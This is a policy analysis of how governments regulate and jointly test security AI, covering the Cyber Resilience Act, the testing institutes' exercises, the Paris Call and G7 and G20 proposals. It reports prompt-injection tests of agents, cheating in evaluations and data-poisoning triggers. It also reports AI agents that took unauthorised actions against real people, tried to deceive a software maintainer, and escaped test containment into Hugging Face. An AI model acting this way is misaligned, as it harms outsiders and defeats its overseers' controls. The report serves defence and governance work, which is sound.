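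The voluntary approach is faster. The White House finished its framework about two months after the order, while the EU's high-risk duties will start more than three years after the AI Act came into force. But a developer that expects an embarrassing result can decline to take part, and a vendor of a weak detector would have even more reason to do so.

### China regulates the service and the security product

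China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that it covers dangers such as models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is guidance and gives outside evaluators no legal right to monitor that training.

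China's binding AI rules apply mainly to companies that offer generative AI services to the public on the mainland. Before launch, a provider may have to complete a security assessment and file information with the authorities. Regulators can inspect training data, the work of the people who labelled it, and the algorithms. After launch, the provider has duties on content, user protection and labelling AI-generated material.

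The intrusion detector would normally fall outside these rules, because the company sells it to organisations and it produces alarms, not text for the public. Adding a public chatbot that answered questions about cyberattacks could bring the product under the rules, and Chinese officials could then examine the data behind it. Zhao points out that merely releasing a model for download may not count as providing a public service. A vendor that sold a security agent only to companies might therefore build it on a downloadable model that no regulator had assessed.

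TC260 also issued a practice guide on deploying and using AI agents securely in July 2026, and in September it asked for comments on a second guide about developing them. Both are relevant to security agents, but neither is a mandatory standard.

The detector still needs approval under an older law. China's Cybersecurity Law, in effect since 2017, requires specialised security products to pass certification or testing by a qualified body before sale, and the official catalogue of these products includes intrusion detection systems. As in the EU, the requirement depends on the product's function, so it would apply even if the detector did not use AI.

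### Britain, Singapore and South Korea

Britain relies mostly on its voluntary code of practice for AI security. The company can sell the detector to a British hospital without following the code, unless the hospital makes it a condition of purchase.

Singapore's guidelines on securing AI systems are voluntary too, but its Cybersecurity Act requires firms that monitor customers' networks to hold a licence. The company would need one if it ran the detector as a service for customers, but not if it only sold them the software. The licence applies to the firm and is not a test of the detector.

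South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as energy, drinking water and health care. This raises much the same question as in Europe about whether software that protects an important system, such as a detector guarding a power plant, is itself high-impact.

| Market | Before the company sells the intrusion detector | What triggers the duty |
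|---|---|---|
| European Union | Outside assessment from December 2027; Article 15 as well if the detector counts as high-risk | The product's function; danger to people or property |
| United States | No duty under the 2026 testing measures | A customer's contract |
| China | Certification or testing by a qualified body; further steps for a public generative AI service | The product's function; access by the public |
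| Britain | No duty under the code of practice | A customer's contract |
| Singapore | A licence if the company monitors customers' networks for them | The type of business |
| South Korea | Duties if the detector counts as high-impact AI | The field in which customers use it |

### Which differences could a shared test remove?

With a shared test method, the company could avoid preparing different robustness evidence for each market. One laboratory could test the detector with an agreed set of disguised attacks, a fixed number of attempts for each and a 1% false-positive rate. The company could include the report in the documentation that the Cyber Resilience Act requires, since the notified body can consider tests by outside laboratories. It could also send the report to an American agency or a British hospital.

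An international test for evasion could enter European law through the Cyber Resilience Act without a new treaty or an amendment to the Act. When the Commission prepares a request for harmonised standards, it has to try to take existing international standards into account. If the European standards bodies refuse the request or miss their deadline, the Commission can, under certain conditions, write common specifications itself.

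An agreed test could also give vague legal terms a practical meaning. Regulators might decide that a disguised attack counts as a known exploitable vulnerability only if it succeeds more than a certain share of the time under the standard threat model. Vendors could then legally sell a thoroughly tested detector, but not one that almost any disguise defeats.

Other differences would remain even if every laboratory got identical results. Testing in the United States is voluntary for developers, and a better test wouldn't change that. Chinese officials can inspect the training data of public AI services, but a foreign company may refuse to hand over that data for commercial or political reasons. China's qualified bodies might run the same test as a European laboratory and still not accept its report, because accepting it means trusting a foreign institution with a decision about domestic security.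 The EU's confidentiality rule would also keep some results from the buyers a shared test was meant to help, unless vendors agreed to publish them.

Laboratories can measure how many more intrusions a detector catches when its operator tolerates more false alarms, but setting a pass mark also requires a policy decision about how many false alarms are worth tolerating. A power company with staff on duty all night may be willing to investigate fifty false alarms to catch one more intruder, while a small hospital with one technician may start ignoring the alarms altogether. A government that mainly wants to protect small hospitals could therefore sensibly choose a different limit from one concerned about its power grid.

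## What are government testing institutes doing together?

Countries that set different pass marks for security AI could still test it in the same way. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) already works on common test methods for AI. Its members are the European Union's AI Office and testing institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain (AISI) and the United States (CAISI). They mostly test general-purpose models, and none of their joint exercises has covered a malware detector or an intrusion detector.

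### From safety institutes to measurement

The institutes founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Before the meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised members to choose urgent work that suited their skills and benefited from collaboration. For example, it suggested seeking agreement on safety frameworks, which are AI companies' plans for managing dangerous models.

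The Network has since moved towards measurement. In December 2025 it dropped its original name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and Britain became its coordinator. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, says in *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* that the new name reflects a longer-term emphasis on rigorous and comparable evaluation. Evaluation methods are probably easier to agree on, because governments that disagree about acceptable risk can still use the same test.

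China is not a member of the Network, so the Chinese bodies that certify intrusion detectors would not help write any test method it agrees on. Members do test Chinese models on their own. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading American models in hacking ability.

### Agents in nine languages

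Members have published reports on their second and third joint testing exercises. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The models only had to hold conversations, and the best results for safe behaviour reached about 99%.

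The third exercise tested agents. The Network released the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account. The models are old now, but the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and those lessons are now more useful than the scores.

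Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Testers gave two models 158 tasks in English and eight other languages, with tools that only simulated real actions. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were ordinary jobs in which a file or web page contained a prompt injection, such as an order to send the user's money to someone else. An agent failed these ordinary jobs if it obeyed the injection or refused to do the work. A test of security agents needs the same rule, because an agent that refused to read any log containing suspicious text would be hard to hijack but useless.

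The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks, averaged across languages, and the smaller one in about 23%. When the tasks involved sensitive information, the smaller model scored 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers think it was less capable in Farsi, not more cautious, since it often failed to operate its tools and so couldn't carry out the injected instructions. They expect it to become less safe in Farsi as it improves. A security assistant that does its job badly could look robust for the same reason, unless testers also measure how well it works without an attack.

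Two other models graded the agents, and people checked the grades. One model disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin, so a regulator couldn't correct for this with a single adjustment. If two countries used different models to grade the same records, they could easily disagree about whether an agent had passed.

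### Three laboratories and a hacking test

AISI led the cybersecurity part and ran the tests with the EU's AI Office and Australia. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. This part tested AI as an attacker. Two models, which Seah and colleagues call E and F, had to solve "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks through some protection to find a hidden string of characters. The puzzles came from two benchmarks, Intercode, which has 79 tasks, and Cybench, which has 40 at a professional level. Each model got ten attempts per task and normally a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

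The institutes then changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the scores.

| Setting | What the testers changed | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Intercode or Cybench | The largest of all |
| Temperature (how random the model's choices are) | Five values from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values; Model F barely changed |
| Token budget | 2.5 million or 5 million | Almost none |
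| Prompt | Two ways of asking for more reasoning | No significant effect |
| Tools | Removed direct access to Python or to the command line | No significant effect, because the models found ways round it |

In one set of standard runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%, respectively. A government that had used only Cybench might have dismissed two models that looked fairly capable on Intercode.

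Results also varied by chance between attempts at the same task. Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model F did the same with 45. A laboratory that counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds will therefore report a much higher score than one that averages the attempts.

Some failures came from mistakes in the tests. One task referred to a file by the wrong name, so four of the ten attempts failed. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's, though a better model might have worked around them. Seah and colleagues recommend checking that every task is solvable and considering whether to exclude tasks that repeatedly fail for technical reasons. They also suggest tuning settings such as temperature for each model, but in their summary they confuse the two models and write that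 F got worse.

The institutes recommend giving a model more tokens than it can usefully spend. That advice still holds, but the token counts are out of date. These two models stopped benefiting from extra tokens before one million, while by 2026 AISI was reporting that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do. An international standard that had fixed the limit at 2.5 million tokens in 2025 would now lead evaluators to underestimate attackers.

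The exercise revealed little about how far laboratories disagree when they run the same test. The institutes first ran the standard setup to check that their arrangements matched, and then each varied different settings. Seah and colleagues compare models, benchmarks and settings, but their statistical model has no term for the laboratory. Countries would need to know how much laboratories disagree before they accepted one another's reports on a malware detector. They could measure this by sending the same detector and files to several laboratories, as measurement institutes do with physical samples.

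The cybersecurity exercise used openly released models, which any member can run. Access to the newest closed models depends on their developers and the US government. In September 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British minister said in October that AISI was evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. Access should be less of an obstacle to joint testing of security AI, because an institute can buy most malware detectors.

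### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the Network published a list of points on which its members agreed. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, testers should decide what they are measuring before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report uncertainty. They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading records of what the model did, and describe each test separately. Members also want tests that cover different languages and realistic conditions, with headline findings that non-specialists can understand. These practices would suit security AI, but they are general enough that two laboratories could follow them and still run quite different tests.

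*Best Practice* (2026), the first guidance document from the Network (NAAIMES), followed in July and is more specific. It is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests on language models, and does not cover red-teaming, tests of agents or the interpretation of results. A laboratory that wanted to attack a malware detector would therefore have to find an attack method elsewhere, but it could use much of the advice on running a test.

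| Recommended practice | Malware detector | Security agent built on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Define exactly what the test measures | Useful: for example, altered malware caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Useful: for example, injections that remove an attack from a summary |
| Score every product by the same rules | Useful | Useful |
| Keep the items used for tuning separate from those used for the final result | Useful when choosing an attack, though the attack may still adapt to each file | Useful |
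| Record the exact version tested | Essential, because vendors retrain often | Essential |
| Compare automatic judges with human ones | Rarely needed, because the detector either flags a file or doesn't | Useful |
| Report prompts, temperature and reasoning effort | Irrelevant to most detectors | Useful |
| Look for signs that the model recognises a test | Irrelevant | Useful |

According to NAAIMES, testers should always score models' answers by the same rules but may need different prompts for different models. A robustness standard could similarly fix the malware collection, the query limit and the definition of a successful attack, while letting testers design a different attack for each detector.

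The NAAIMES document explains at length how to bring out a model's best performance, because a careless tester may underestimate what it can do. Someone testing a detector's robustness has to do the opposite and bring out its worst performance, so the effort should go into improving the attack. A robustness test also has to leave the developer's safeguards on, while NAAIMES only asks evaluators to record and justify their choice of whether to do so.

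NAAIMES also warns that models may cheat, for example by searching for the answers online or finding a solution file left in the test environment. In the same month, AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A security agent with internet access could look up a known file and seem to have analysed it, though ordinary malware detectors don't search for answers.

Members have written their own answers to some of the open questions on the February list. Singapore AISI argues in *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* that a test must reflect the system's purpose and the setting where people use it. For a security agent, this would mean including the log feed, the filters around the model and the actions the agent is allowed to take. France's institute suggests starting with the decision the test will inform and running light tests before expensive ones.

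According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute wants evaluators to be as transparent as possible about their aims and methods, but to withhold sensitive material such as cyber datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. This would let a hospital see how a laboratory tested a detector without giving attackers the altered files used in the test. The member institutes plan to work next on best practices for testing agents, which could help with security agents even without a separate document on them.

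### A proposal on prompt injection

A proposal published on OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, goes further on hostile input. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* gives its authors' views, not those of the OECD or its members. It covers the security of AI systems in general, but its first priority, prompt injection, is also a main danger to security agents.

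According to the proposal, attackers can reuse some prompt injections across different tasks and models, and software can increasingly generate and improve them, so tests have to include adaptive attacks. The proposal calls for research into why some attacks transfer more readily than others. It also suggests grouping attacks by the technique they use to manipulate the model, as MLCommons, an industry and academic body that develops benchmarks, has done recently.

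Four kinds of cooperation would support this:

- shared benchmarks and testing environments for prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoning and weaknesses in agents
- better channels for reporting AI vulnerabilities, which often don't fit existing procedures for software bugs
- common reference points for secure design, including how to write threat models
- regular exchanges between governments, researchers and companies

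The G7 and the OECD's partnership on AI would lead the work, starting under France's G7 presidency. The Network's members would help align test methods, and national cybersecurity agencies would take part from the beginning.

Suppose an institute in Japan found an injected log entry that made one security agent leave an intrusion out of its report. Under such a scheme, it could send the entry securely to the other members, who would test it on products sold in their own countries and learn how widespread the flaw was before an attacker did. They would also have to adapt the entry for each product, because an agent that ignores the original wording may obey a different version.

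Attackers can also plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, where they may affect later sessions, according to the article. A laboratory that reset the agent after every test case would miss this attack. The article also cites a joint 2025 poisoning study by Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that as few as 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. Methods for detecting such triggers exist but don't yet work reliably on all models.

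The proposal is still a thin basis for a standard. It doesn't set a threat model, a way to count successful attacks or a deadline, and doesn't identify who would pay for the shared test environments. A benchmark of working injections would also conflict with Canada's advice to withhold such material, so members would have to decide who could see it.

### When a test reached real people

A test of AI agents' hacking ability can harm outsiders if the agents go beyond the test. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them. It gave the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

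| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI investigated and found no real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test.

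The rate of nine runs out of 43, about a fifth, is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some agents reused accounts and material that earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not independent. AISI also can't tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the last day, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents at work, which might have caught the behaviour days earlier.

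AISI blames the setup for part of what happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the permitted scope to solve the task. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk for those earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct, so fixing the instructions would not have been enough. The Network's guidance of the same month already advised evaluators to disable internet access where it wasn't essential, though the aim was to prevent cheating.

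OpenAI had similar trouble. In July, it disclosed that models in an internal test had escaped from an isolated environment through a software flaw and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, an agent that was supposed to be training without internet access reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models, then resumed in October with internet access blocked. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had used agents to search for weaknesses in the few connections it had kept, and the agents found ways to get limited internet access through almost every one. AISI's agents used access they had been given, while OpenAI's got past restrictions, so testers have to control permissions and check that the barriers work.

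### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and promised three changes. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its testing.

Cyber tests used to have internet access by default, but staff must now justify it for each test, and detailed network controls limit what an agent can reach. New monitoring can flag or block actions outside the permitted scope as tests run. Test designers must assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and must limit in advance what it could do. They must also check that agents can solve the task in the intended way.

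By December, AISI was again publishing results, including those from the simulated company network with the misconfigured router. According to Help Net Security, the Centre had helped review that network's security design. The misconfiguration didn't put outsiders at risk, but it shows that even a carefully reviewed environment can contain errors that an agent may find before the testers do.

A joint programme for testing security AI would need similar precautions. Testers would handle working malware and, as hacking models improve, will probably use AI agents to look for ways past a detector. An agent told to evade a product could try its files on real users or on the vendor's own servers. If ten countries ran the same test, it would be only as safe as the laboratory with the weakest controls, so members would need to agree on rules for containment, monitoring and reporting incidents before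 they shared the attacks.

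## What have governments proposed to one another?

The testing institutes can agree on methods, but their governments decide what they test, who sees the results and whether anyone has to act on them. Governments made several proposals on these points in 2026. Most concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and respond to fears that these models will hack into systems or escape human control.

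| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Main subject | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | G7 "trusted partners" scheme, under discussion | AI's hacking ability, turned to defence | Access to advanced American models |
| September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | AI in general | Mandatory tests before release |
| September and November | US-China incident channel and exchange of methods | AI in general | Warnings, and ways to test models before release |
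| October | UK-Canada partnership | AI in general | Compatible standards, coordinated evaluations |
| 9 November | Paris Call | AI in general, with hacking as a named risk | Common evaluation, published results, alerts |
| 15 November | Pax Silica declaration | AI in general | A planned working group on AI security |
| 30 November | Britain's "Manchester Compact" for the G20 | AI in general | Independent checks on developers |

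No entry in the last column is a test of whether security AI withstands attempts to deceive it. Some of the proposals could produce parts of such a test, and others would increase the need for one.

### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text.

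Signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards and methods. They want it to focus on loss of control and dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They expect the Network to help make results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions.

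They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress test results. This is the part most useful for security AI. A company building a security agent on a frontier model could look up how often prompt injections hijacked that model, if an evaluator had published the figure and the format required evaluators to report the number of attempts and the attacker's knowledge. A maker of malware detectors would find much less, because its classifier isn't a frontier model. Evaluators would probably also treat a collection of altered malware as sensitive and leave it out.

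Under the second commitment, on responsibility, signatories will comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, and independent evaluators will check that they do. Since each country's authorities choose the standards, two signatories could both keep this promise while following different rules. Developers agree to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to maintain ways of shutting a model down, even during training. They will support outside evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could read as permission to continue its current practices.

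Developers also acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a way of removing a model's trained refusals. Anyone who can download a capable model can remove its safeguards against its use for hacking. The signatories want to address that risk without losing the benefits of open models, but they don't say how.

The third commitment is to share warnings. Governments and companies would align how they classify incidents and quickly pass on information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control. They would build on existing arrangements for responding to cyberattacks and explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

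Whether such warnings would cover security AI depends on how incidents are classified. If criminals found a way to get almost any file past a malware detector sold in thirty countries, a national cyber agency would want to know at once. But the AI would have kept running normally under its operators' control, so an official whose form listed only escaped models and AI-led attacks might not report it.

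### Who signed?

The official lists of states differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's page also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

The longer list is probably a mistake and seems to include everyone at the meeting. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists the leaders who attended, according to the French presidency, and adding France gives exactly the nine on the Dutch list. Japan decided not to join the text, at least at first, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). The government's chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, reportedly said the next day that Japan should not prejudge any particular approach. At the meeting, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had called cyberattacks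 an urgent problem and urged international cooperation.

Canada's list of signatories also includes four civil-society groups and ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The companies signed as developers of AI models, although Microsoft also sells malware detectors. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign, according to Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. China, Google and Meta have not signed either. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the list of participants included no official representative of the European Union. That absence matters for security products because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, not national law, will decide what a malware detector must do before it can be sold in the EU. Finland, France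 and the Netherlands, all EU members, could ask for more when they buy detectors for themselves, but they can't turn the Paris Call into a market rule on their own.

### No deadline and no penalty

The declaration isn't binding. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's statement included no timetable or sanctions, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* finds it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, told reporters that the text lacked enforcement power. The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk, so signatories could evaluate the same model, publish the same results and still disagree about whether to allow it.

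Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's content, but that voluntary promises have failed before when no regulator followed them up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

The lack of sanctions is a strong objection to relying on the declaration to restrain developers. It is a weaker objection to the plan for a shared reporting format, because technical standards often spread without penalties. ETSI turned a voluntary British code into a European standard in about ten months, but it had a finished draft and a committee to work on it. The Paris signatories have announced neither for their evaluation framework, so the lack of a timetable is probably a bigger problem for a test method than the lack of sanctions.

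### The call from Finland and Norway

Seven weeks earlier, a larger group of governments had asked for more in the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. The signatories included the European Union, Germany, Australia, Canada, South Africa and Turkey. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Singapore was the only Asian signatory.

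According to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, the leaders want companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments would coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The leaders also suggest exploring a new international institution.

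The statement's wording reflects the summer's incidents. It says that capable AI systems have recently bypassed testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real systems without permission. It is therefore about AI in general, with hacking as the main example of what can go wrong. It does not cover detectors that fail to notice such intrusions.

The request for access to evaluation in every region would matter a lot if governments applied it to security AI. A country with no testing laboratory now relies on vendors' claims when it buys malware detectors. Access to another country's robustness tests would help it more than a seat on a standards committee.

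### The American position, and access to models as a prize

President Trump told the General Assembly that week that the United States wanted no part in what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). American officials have been more willing to cooperate when they can choose the partners and the terms.

At the G7 summit in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, leaders discussed an early proposal for a "trusted partners" scheme, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Under the scheme, selected countries or companies could use advanced AI models to build stronger cyber defences against rivals like China. Shortly before the summit, Trump had told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, on national security grounds. One of these models, Mythos,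 is good at finding flaws in software, which helps defenders but could also help attackers.

This is one of the few intergovernmental proposals that directly concern security AI. It would decide who gets a powerful defensive tool, but the reported discussions don't cover how well that tool resists deception. If a European bank joined the scheme and used an American model to search its logs for intruders, the model might spot attacks much better than the bank's old software. But nobody would have tested whether a prompt injection in the logs could hijack the bank's agent, and a successful injection might also work on other partners' agents built on the same model. A simple addition would require partners to share the results of such tests with one another.

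In a more modest joint statement, the summit's leaders said they would ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. This is an economic study of AI in general, and the account of the statement mentions no test of AI systems.

European leaders at Évian argued for both access to the best AI models and rules for AI. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models. "We use each other's trusted technology," she said, and she praised American moves to make companies release powerful models responsibly. Macron called for stronger international regulation and warned of AI's effects on democratic societies, according to DPA's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026). The two aims conflict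 somewhat, because the more Europe depends on Washington for defensive models, the harder it becomes to insist on European tests of them.

### The United States and China

China and the United States signed neither the September call nor the Paris Call, but they held direct talks in May. The Straits Times reported that senior officials from both countries met on 20 September, four days before a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, and pledged further talks on AI safety. The two countries also agreed that month on a channel for AI incidents, and in November they planned to exchange methods of testing models before release.

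These steps are easier to announce than to carry out. A channel begins to work when each side has named the officials who will answer it, both have agreed on what to report, and someone has used it in a real emergency. An exchange of methods begins to work when one country's laboratory can run the other's test and get a similar result.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test and into Hugging Face's systems, which shows why the channel would be useful. If an American company's agents did the same to a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would see an attack coming from the United States and might have only hours to decide whether it was deliberate. A message through an agreed channel could help if they believed it. The channel would address the consequences of AI's hacking ability, but it would not help measure how well detectors notice intrusions.

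Exchanging test methods is closer to what a common standard would need, but it covers models before release, not security products. Extending it to malware detectors would be difficult because each government suspects the other of writing some of the malware. A Chinese laboratory that explained its best way of disguising a file would reveal what it could get past American defences, and an American laboratory would face the same problem.

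China and the United States could more safely exchange the less secret parts of a test. They could agree to report results at the same false-positive rate and query limits, and to state whether the attacker had a copy of the model. Neither would have to hand over a working attack. A buyer in Kenya or Brazil could then at least compare reports from a Chinese certification body and an American laboratory.

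### Pax Silica

The United States is also organising cooperation among countries it has chosen. Pax Silica, a partnership it began in December 2025, mainly aims to secure supplies of the chips, minerals and other inputs that AI depends on. A declaration of 15 November 2026 includes plans for a working group on AI security. Japan and Britain are among the countries working with the United States in this field, according to *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026).

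Supply chains matter to security AI mainly because attackers can poison the data and ready-made models that a detector's maker buys. A working group could usefully agree on how suppliers should record where data and models come from. ETSI already asks developers who train on public data to keep such records. The records would help investigators after a poisoning attack, but a separate test is needed to show how a detector behaves when someone disguises a file.

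A small group of allies can move faster than the United Nations, and because its members already share intelligence, they might be willing to exchange examples of real attacks as well as general advice. But a standard agreed by such a group would look like it served one side. China has objected to the declaration. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China had already opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and backed discussion of an international AI body within the United Nations.

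A Chinese regulator would therefore have a political reason to reject even a technically sound Pax Silica test for detectors. Partners could reduce this problem by publishing the test method and keeping only the attack files within the group. Any country could then adopt the method without joining, although a government that had already denounced the group might be embarrassed to do so.

### The United Nations

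In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who summarise the evidence each year, and governments and others discuss policy at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so the panel could report that detectors fail under adaptive attacks or that published tests are hard to compare, but it couldn't set a pass mark.

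Both bodies deal only with AI outside the military domain, but cybersecurity doesn't divide neatly into military and civilian. The same detector may protect a hospital and an army's payroll office, and the same disguised file may come from a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. A robustness test for commercial products would fit the panel's remit, but governments' own use of evasion techniques falls outside it.

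Governments discuss those questions in a permanent UN process on digital security, which replaced a temporary working group in 2026. The process deals with how states behave in cyberspace and takes decisions by consensus, so one government can block a text. It is therefore unlikely to produce a technical standard. It could be a better place for promises about conduct, such as not poisoning the data that other countries use to build their defences.

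At a United Nations event on AI in cybersecurity, the moderator spoke of AI's potential to improve cyber defence and asked participants how countries could share the benefits fairly, according to a UN transcript. Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI, gave the introductory remarks.

Fair sharing could easily come to mean giving poorer countries free or cheap tools. A ministry that received a detector this way would have little power to demand evidence about it, and perhaps no staff who could test it. Its version might also be older than the one the donor's own agencies use, with weaknesses that attackers had already learned to exploit. Donors could partly address these problems by sending the latest robustness results with each tool and promising updates for a fixed period.

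The UN has also taken up frontier models at a higher level. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the September call, and the Security Council scheduled a meeting on AI for 23 September with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, and major AI companies. The United States and China, which had declined to sign the call two days before the meeting, can each veto any binding decision by the Council.

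### Britain, Canada and the G20

The most detailed plans for common standards come from Britain. It renewed its AI security partnership with Canada in October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, the two countries will develop interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake" of suitable security practices, and will identify priorities for common international standards. They will share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will also explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges between their testing institutes.

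The word "recognition" brings the partnership between Canada and Britain closer to mutual recognition than anything in the Paris Call, though recognising a practice is a smaller commitment than accepting a foreign test certificate. The partnership covers AI security in general and doesn't name a robustness test, but it would be a convenient place to try one. A laboratory in each country could test the same malware detector. If the two countries couldn't agree on a figure, thirty countries would be unlikely to.

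Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a much larger agreement. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency, and IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* gives the date of the leaders' summit in Manchester as 27–28 November 2027. His office sets out four guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

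- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

These proposals cover AI generally, and mostly concern frontier models that might improve themselves without human direction. Cyberattacks were part of the reason for urgency. Burnham said the government was treating a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's welfare system, as AI-enabled. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Investigators had not established who attacked the department, and the rise in reports may partly reflect organisations becoming better at recognising AI's involvement.

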